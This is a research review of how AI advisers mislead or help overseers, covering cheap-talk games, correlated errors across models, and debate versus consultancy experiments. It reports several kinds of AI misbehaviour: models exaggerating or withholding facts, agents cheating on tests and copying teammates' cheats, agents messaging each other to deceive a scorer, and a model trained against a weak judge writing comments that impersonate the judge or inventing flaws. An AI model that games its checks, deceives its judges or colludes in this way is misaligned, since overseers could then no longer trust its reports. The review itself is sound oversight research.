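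The highest rate of misreporting in the competitive game was about 50 percent. When there are only two choices, a message that is false half the time carries no information, so the models that reached this rate were close to babbling, as theory predicts. The form of the answer may partly explain why these results differ from Hasani Balyani and colleagues'. An adviser who reports a number can shade it slightly and leave the truth recoverable, but a false answer to an A-or-B question is the opposite of the truth. The players' interests also conflicted completely in this game and only slightly in the other.

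Language models sometimes reveal too much even to opponents. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) describes tests with The Chameleon, a game in which every player but one knows a secret. The players who know it try to identify the outsider without giving the secret away. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families identified the outsider but revealed too much, and won much less often than even trivial strategies would. This is better evidence that models habitually reveal too much than the cheap-talk experiment is, because here the extra information hurt the players who gave it.

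When a receiver can check some claims, a model may leave out facts instead of lying. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), one language model described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The description covered 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable. Each claim lowered the adviser's payoff, each check lowered the receiver's, and the adviser incurred a penalty if a reliable check exposed a lie.

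Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the adviser and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the adviser invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact the adviser mentioned, the adviser almost never invented facts, but it mentioned mainly the favourable ones, as people did in the disclosure experiments. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it saw the true values and least accurate when it could check nothing.

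In the games with 24 facts, the advisers left out facts that accounted for at least half of the total importance. As receivers, at least three of the five models hardly lowered their estimates of the missing facts below the average they would have expected before hearing anything. This resembles human naivety about silence, but it is not clearly a mistake, since an adviser might also have stayed silent to avoid the cost of making a claim. Receivers could also be too suspicious. GPT-5 mini rejected true claims that accounted for about 22 percent of the total importance.

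Doing well as an adviser did not predict doing well as a receiver. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the best advisers and one of the weaker receivers, while Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. An overseer who uses one model to judge another's advice should therefore not assume that the more persuasive model is the better judge. More capable models do seem to be more persuasive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested a single adviser who chose what information to reveal, and found that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted receivers' beliefs considerably further than weaker ones.

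### People buying from language models

All the receivers in these studies were programs. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had people play several kinds of economic game against a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each of the persuasion game's 20 rounds, a seller offers a new product at a fixed price, knowing whether the product is good or bad. The seller gains from every sale, but the buyer gains only from good products. In one version, the price is $100, a third of the products are good and worth $120, and the rest are worth nothing. A buyer who learns nothing from the seller's messages should never buy.

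If the game is played once, theory predicts that the seller's messages will carry no information about quality. Over 20 rounds, however, a buyer who learns the quality after each round can stop trusting a seller who lies, so the seller has a reason to be honest some of the time.

Human buyers earned substantially more than any of the 13 language models that Shapira and colleagues tested as buyers. On a scale where Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 0 as a buyer, people scored about 55 and the best model, Mistral Large, scored about 28. The experiment recruited 3,405 people across all the games and both roles, which means that far fewer were buyers.

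This result is encouraging, but it shows only that people did better than language models from 2024 and 2025. It does not show that they could tell when the seller was misleading them, since earnings don't measure how often people bought a bad product because the seller had praised it. The buyers also learned the true quality after every round, which an overseer often cannot do, and their seller was much weaker than current models.

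When language models played each other, outcomes were worse with free text than with a yes-or-no signal. Buyers were 9 to 19 percentage points less likely to buy good products and 2 to 22 points less likely to refuse bad ones, depending on the other rules. Minozzi and Woon's human receivers, by contrast, did at least as well with free text as with numbers. The games differ too much to tell whether the players or the task caused the different results.

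Simulated buyers are also an imperfect guide to real ones. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 36 pairs of models on 3,180 buying decisions that people made in these games without knowing that the seller was a language model. Each pair was the same model before and after the training that makes a model helpful and agreeable. In 32 pairs, the version without this training predicted people's decisions better. The trained versions did better in the first round of a game, when the players had no history together.

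### Several biased models at once

Apart from debates, experiments that put two or more biased language models before one receiver are hard to find. Mahmud and colleagues leave games with several models, which might collude, to future work. The closest test, El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), studies competition to be chosen. A language model wrote pairs of sales pitches for the same product, and twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the two pitches. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the pitches on the ones most customers preferred, and in one version also on the customers' comments. They did the same with election messages and social media posts.

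Training on both choices and comments made Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive. Its pitches beat the untrained model's about 56 percent of the time, and real people also preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. That is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, though El and Zou describe it as a 14 percent rise.

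The results for other tasks varied. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen3 8B but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama. In sales, training Qwen on choices alone raised misrepresentation from 0.9 to 1.4 percent with almost no gain in persuasiveness. False claims therefore did not always increase as models learned to win, but they usually did, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful.

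The experiment did not test a single seller trained to persuade customers without a rival, so the extra false claims might come from training for persuasion in general rather than from competition. The two sellers also had the same aim, unlike advisers with opposed biases, and neither had a reason to expose the other's false claims. Since both pitches described the same product, the choice between them had no right answer, and the results cannot show whether hearing two sellers brought customers closer to the truth.

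## Whether several AI systems count as several independent advisers

In most of the experiments with two advisers, both advisers knew the state exactly, and the receiver knew the direction of each one's bias. An overseer who consults two AI systems usually has neither advantage. The systems may be wrong about the state, and in the same way. If both honestly report the same mistake, their answers will match, so checking for disagreement won't reveal it.

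### What three matching answers are worth

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and the overseer follows the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. If the advisers always err together, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser.

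For an intermediate case, suppose the advisers all copy the same source on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, with 80 percent accuracy either way. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then 0.5.

| Advisers' errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 84.8% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
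| Always shared | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

Shared errors mislead an overseer most when the advisers all agree. An overseer who hears three matching answers and assumes the advisers are independent will expect the answers to be wrong about once in 65 times. In the intermediate case, they are wrong about once in seven times.

Adding advisers would improve accuracy only up to a limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows this for language models with correlated errors. In the intermediate case, even an unlimited number of advisers would be right only 90 percent of the time, because they would still copy a wrong answer on 10 percent of the questions.

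A majority can also be right less often than a single adviser. Suppose that two of the three advisers are wrong on 30 percent of questions, with each pair equally likely, and that all three are right on the rest. Each adviser is then right 80 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company HuggingFace, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. This excludes agreement that arises because both models are right.

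The wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on Helm and 42 percent on HuggingFace, compared with 33 and 13 percent if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are plausible enough that even unrelated models choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. But an overseer still has to worry about these plausible wrong answers, because they can win a majority vote even among unrelated models.

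Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accurate models with a different measure:

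similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.42, on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical models score 1. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option.

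Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and answered multiple-choice questions. There is less evidence on free-text advice.

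### Different companies, similar errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison may not be fair. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good, unbiased forecasts would reduce the expected squared error by about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

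*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that made rough numerical estimates. If the biases of 15 models were unrelated, averaging would shrink the typical bias to about a quarter of its size, but in three of the four data sets it barely reduced the bias. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models that answer questions about images are together equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge other models' answers.

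The table gives correlations between errors. The studies calculate errors differently, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Closely related models | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 (same model, asked twice) | 0.59 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 (different families) |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36 to 0.39 (same base model and training method, different random seed) | 0.24 |

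A different model therefore adds more than a second copy of the same one, but it is still far from independent. A different developer doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from a second model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the fact-checking judge. Replacing a single judge's verdicts with a team's gained 10 percentage points when the team's errors were least like the judge's, and 3 points when the errors were most alike. The comparison covers only six arrangements, but it suggests that an overseer should measure how models err instead of relying on who made them.

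Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set and 6 of 200 in a hard one, or about 3 percent of each. This is far more than the pairwise correlations predict, even when only one model per provider is included. On a few of these questions, the answer key may be wrong rather than the models.

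On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. To identify that model, an overseer would need questions with known answers. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

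Shared errors also make one AI system less useful for checking another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for example, rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

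### People count repeated information twice

An overseer who knew that several advisers relied on the same source could give their agreement less weight. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people do this. Participants estimated an unknown number from four computer-generated reports and earned more for accuracy. In one version, each report was a separate, imperfect reading of the number. In the other, the first report was one such reading, and each of the other three was the average of that reading and a new one. Participants knew how the computer produced the reports.

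Suppose the four readings are 40, 100, 100 and 80, so the best estimate is their average, 80. In the second version, the participant sees 40, 70, 70 and 60. Doubling each of the last three reports and subtracting 40 recovers the original readings. Someone who averages the reports instead gets 60, because the first reading has influenced all four reports. Enke and Zimmermann's measure of neglect is 0 for someone who answers 80 and 1 for someone who answers 60.

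Each version had 47 participants. Median neglect was 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not (Enke and Zimmermann, appendix). A participant with the median level of neglect would have answered about 66 in the example. Raising the stakes, which nearly doubled average earnings, left the medians almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.02. In a simpler version of the task, the median with overlapping reports fell to zero, so people can correct for repetition when the calculation is easy. Individuals differed a great deal in both versions.

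An overseer of AI systems has a harder task than these participants, who had everything they needed to correct for the overlap. Nobody can tell the overseer how much of one model's answer depends on text that another model also learned from. Without test questions that have known answers, even an overseer who fully understands the problem won't know how much less weight to give the overlapping answers.

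### Biases that nobody has measured

A bias is a lean towards a particular decision, whereas a shared mistake can come from ignorance alone. Many AI systems could acquire the same bias in training. Companies use similar rating methods and train their models on overlapping collections of text, which may favour one side of a question. Vaid (2026) notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that developers train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer, and that the models tend to agree with their users as a result. Copies of one model presumably share all of its biases.

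A tendency to agree with the user doesn't fit the laboratory games well, because it has no fixed direction. Two systems with this tendency might both tell a hopeful overseer that the hospital's software is safe, and both tell a worried overseer that it isn't. The second system's answer would then make the overseer more confident without providing any new information.

When all the advisers are biased in the same direction, no mixture of their interests cancels the bias, so the guarantee in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* does not apply. Even opposed biases are less useful if the overseer doesn't know their size. In Minozzi and Woon's experiments with private biases, advisers exaggerated more as the rounds went on.

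AI systems vary widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from one company can therefore differ more than models from rival companies. Small gaps mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

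A cheating rate measures how often a model misbehaves, but not which decision the misbehaviour favours. Suppose two advisers each give the wrong answer on 10 percent of software changes. If one only misses dangers and the other only raises false alarms, every error produces a disagreement that the overseer can investigate. If both only miss dangers, they may both approve the same unsafe change.

The cheating that Gray Swan measures may even run in the same direction across models, because an agent that cheats on a task usually makes its work look more successful than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in every capability evaluation run by the institute, a British government body that tests AI models. But a model that cheats on its own tasks might still give fair advice about another system's work. To find the direction of a model's bias as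 an adviser, someone would have to ask it questions with known answers, some favouring each side, and record which way it errs.

### Advisers in contact with each other

The argument from competition assumes that each adviser decides separately. For example, if two advisers with the same bias agree to exaggerate by the same amount, choosing the lower of their reports no longer protects the receiver, and the matching reports would look like confirmation.

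Advisers with exactly opposite biases have less reason to coordinate, because with squared losses a wrong decision hurts one of them more than it helps the other. Coordination is therefore mainly a danger when the advisers share another interest, such as getting their work approved. The experiments with human advisers described above offer little guidance on coordination, because none let two advisers agree in advance on what to say.

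There is better evidence that AI agents influence each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass the test only by breaking their instructions, but they could also report the fault. In one experiment with teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat.

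In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share who cheated after three rounds from 30 to 12 percent. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate cheat successfully.

These agents copied each other without a joint plan, but an overseer would still be wrong to treat their answers as separate opinions. A case from July 2026 looks more like coordination. Faisal reports that during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They all came from one company and were taking the same test, so the case doesn't show that rival companies' systems would cooperate this way.

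Keeping AI advisers apart would prevent them from copying each other's answers, but it would not make copies of one model independent. Two copies asked the same question may give the same misleading answer even if they never communicate.

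## Experiments in which people judge between two arguing AI systems

Even if two AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, an overseer can tell them to argue for different answers. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. They hoped that training systems to win debates would make the systems more truthful, because they assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

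In a typical experiment, researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign each answer to an AI debater. The debaters are often copies of the same model. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, then reads and replies to the other's arguments in later rounds. After about three rounds, a judge who doesn't know the answer reads the transcript and picks an answer. In some experiments, the judge can also ask questions during the debate.

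Advisers in most of the laboratory games chose what to report, so their choice could be informative. In a debate, the judge knows beforehand that each answer will have a defender, and can learn which answer is right only from the arguments. The advisers' interests are also completely opposed, and each can respond to the other.

The usual control is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge questions it. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer to argue for half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed this as a worst case, to represent AI systems that have learned to sound truthful without being truthful. Consultancy is a harsher control than the single adviser in the laboratory games, who was free to tell the truth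 and often did.

### Quoting a text the judge cannot read

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. The arguments did not help people who hadn't read the full text choose between the answers. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

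Michael and colleagues had more success with a similar task. Their debaters were also people, most of them from New York University's debate team, and they could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. The software highlighted exact quotations, so debaters could quote selectively but couldn't make up quotations unnoticed. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, again with checked quotations. Their human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help.

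In both experiments, the two debaters had the same evidence, could withhold but not forge it, and wanted opposite decisions. Milgrom and Roberts showed that under roughly these conditions, even a naive receiver should learn the truth. Judges in the 2023 experiment did not always do so, partly because each debater could quote only 250 characters per turn and partly because the debaters made mistakes. In 46 percent of the wrong decisions after a debate, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52 percent of the errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with the same story could have pointed that evidence out.

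For debate to help, the opponent has to be skilled enough. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate was no better than consultancy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with language models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it sometimes made the judge less accurate, particularly when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

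### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people disagree strongly, COVID-19, whereas judges of the science-fiction questions had no opinion to defend. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged whether claims were true or false, drawn from 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite, and judges could question them in each of three rounds.

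Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in 448 consultancies, where they heard a lone consultant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. After consultancy, mainstream judges were 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, so it includes the mainstream judges' decline after consultancy. A test of whether debate's advantage depended on judges' prior beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

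*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and no tool to prove that a quotation was real.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example about whether people have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these choices to balance the numbers of people who started with true and false general beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research into them and gave up. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. The table shows how often they were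 right.

| Condition | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussing it with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

These groups add up to 493 people, but the paper counts 507 in total. Only the second row shows a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests.

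That improvement of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. The 92 judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, while those who questioned a consultant started slightly above it. The last two groups in the table also read a debate and answered the same question again before any discussion. The 324 judges in these three groups went from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, a gain of about 10 points. This is much too large to be chance, since 58 judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one and only 25 did the reverse.

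It is less certain that debate beat consultancy, because only 80 people questioned a consultant. If the two methods were equally good, a difference in gains as large as the one between these 324 judges and the consultancy group would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Most judges with a false general belief remained wrong. In the group of 92, their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, while the accuracy of those whose general belief was true rose from 62 to 70 percent.

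### What the opponent prevents

People did about ten points better with debate than with consultancy in all four studies.

| Study | What debaters could cite | Without or before advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Checked quotations from a hidden story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Checked quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
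| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing the judge could check | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate and consultancy both raised accuracy most when advisers could quote a text hidden from the judge. Checked quotations seem to have made all advice more useful to human judges without making the second adviser more valuable, though they may have increased the second adviser's value when the judges were language models. Khan and colleagues' model judges were right 76 percent of the time with debate and 54 percent with consultancy, a much wider gap than model judges usually show when they can see everything the debaters see. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different questions, debaters and judges.

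Separating the judges who started out right from those who started out wrong shows the second adviser's contribution more clearly. The next table gives the rates for each group, calculated from the published results. For Carro and colleagues, the debate column covers all 324 judges.

| | Rahman: debate | Rahman: consultancy | Carro: debate | Carro: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started right, ended wrong | 15% | 31% | 16% | 44% |
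| Started wrong, ended right | 45% | 46% | 35% | 41% |

Consultants corrected mistaken judges at least as often as debates did. But they misled far more of the judges who had been right, because no opponent objected when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In these two studies, then, having an opponent helped almost entirely by protecting judges from misleading consultants.

In the COVID-19 study, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, even without an opponent. Judges switched answers 75 percent of the time when a consultant contradicted a wrong answer, compared with 51 percent when a consultant contradicted a right one.

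Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues scored judges by the squared gap between their stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always stated 50 percent would score 0.25. The average was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

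### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and took each group's majority answer before and after the debate. Accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, or from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence.

Most of this rise came from the debate, since the individual members of these groups also improved by about 13 points. The 324 judges were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate, so voting added perhaps 4 to 7 points. If three judges were each right 59 percent of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right about 63 percent of the time, which is close to the observed result.

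People were no more accurate after discussing the debate with one another for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 points.

Before the discussions, judges' confidence still helped predict whether they were right. Judges who had read a debate were right 61 percent of the time overall, but 74 percent of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75. An overseer could accept the confident judgments and investigate the rest. Raising the threshold to 85 hardly improved accuracy, and only 28 percent of judgments met it.

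### Language models as judges

Training AI systems on debates requires judging a very large number of them, so researchers would like language models to be the judges. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was close to significant. Three small open models became less accurate, the worst falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

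The stronger models had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed some judges to hold a true or false general belief. Of the five larger models, all but Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate after a debate, two of them significantly. But the researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may reflect how each model interpreted conflicting instructions.

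Panels of seven judges from the same model were no more accurate than panels of three, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In these panels, judges tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. Seven judges from different models, given different personas, improved from 58 to 64 percent when they discussed the debate. This fits the evidence on shared errors, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

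Rahman and colleagues got better results. When GPT-4o judged debates, it was right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as people, and 78.5 percent when the researchers gave it human personas and told the debaters about them. Debate beat consultancy for every model judge they tried. Their debaters had sources to cite, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different claims and models.

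### When nobody assigns the sides

Assigning sides guarantees that one adviser argues for something false, which a real overseer would have no reason to request. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by letting the critic choose its side. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the control, the judge heard only from the proposer.

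The researchers scored judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges who stopped approving wrong solutions.

In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. One judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16 to 31 percent with one. The Mannheim buyers also became less careful when several sellers competed for them.

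With only five combinations, other explanations are possible. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add mathematics problems and emphasise that the judge must be capable enough to benefit from debate.

An opposing view mattered more in these tests than the exchange of replies. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change how well the judges did, and a second adviser who simply defended its own answer did not help as much as a critic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result. When two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, judges were right about 77 percent of the time, close to their accuracy with debate.

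Assigned sides may also make debate look more reliable than it would be between systems that sincerely disagree. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked models moral and other contested questions, recorded their consistent opinions, and had them debate both sides. The models persuaded a judge more often when they defended the opinions they had given earlier. A debater ordered to defend an error might therefore argue less convincingly than a system that had made the same error itself. But the evidence is mixed, because another model rated the arguments against a debater's own opinion as better written. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether judges got closer to the truth.

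### Persuasion and training

Khan and colleagues tested whether better debaters are simply better at winning whichever side they have, which would make debate dangerous. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model found most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

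The result for debate came from questions with checked quotations, and the truth may have less of an advantage without them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive with truths and falsehoods when people were unsure of the answer. Falsehoods were less persuasive than truths only when people were already confident of the truth. In general, confidence did not reliably protect people from error, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

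Choosing the best of 16 arguments also puts much less pressure on a judge than training does, because in training a model can learn the judge's weaknesses over thousands of attempts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of that stronger pressure by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model acting as judge and providing the rewards. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

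When the model only presented solutions, it soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. This behaviour did not appear when a critic trained alongside the model and received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

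Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap to that model. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak by two points, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Even then it criticized trivial ambiguities in correct solutions, which it had been instructed to confirm. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, the critic invented quotations and flaws. Letting the first model reply made up for much of this, so replies may be more useful in training than they were in Elasky and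 colleagues' tests.

Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will usually teach models to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict what the models can do. They also worry that the word limit stops critics from explaining subtle errors. The problems they used had answers that a computer could check, and the judge was not a person. No one has yet shown the same benefit on questions of judgment, where plausible falsehoods may be harder to expose.

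### Why a second adviser helped here

These results seem to conflict with the laboratory experiments in Hong Kong and elsewhere that found no significant benefit from a second opinion on a single question. This is partly because the Hong Kong experiment was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

The choice of control also matters. The lone advisers in Hong Kong were usually informative, whereas half of the consultants in the AI experiments had to defend a falsehood. A judge who couldn't tell which consultants were honest had a lot to gain from hearing an opponent. This can't be the whole explanation, because Elasky and colleagues' critics helped in three of five cases even though the proposer could defend whatever answer it thought right. But those judges were language models, and none of the four experiments with human judges compared debate with an adviser who could choose its own answer.

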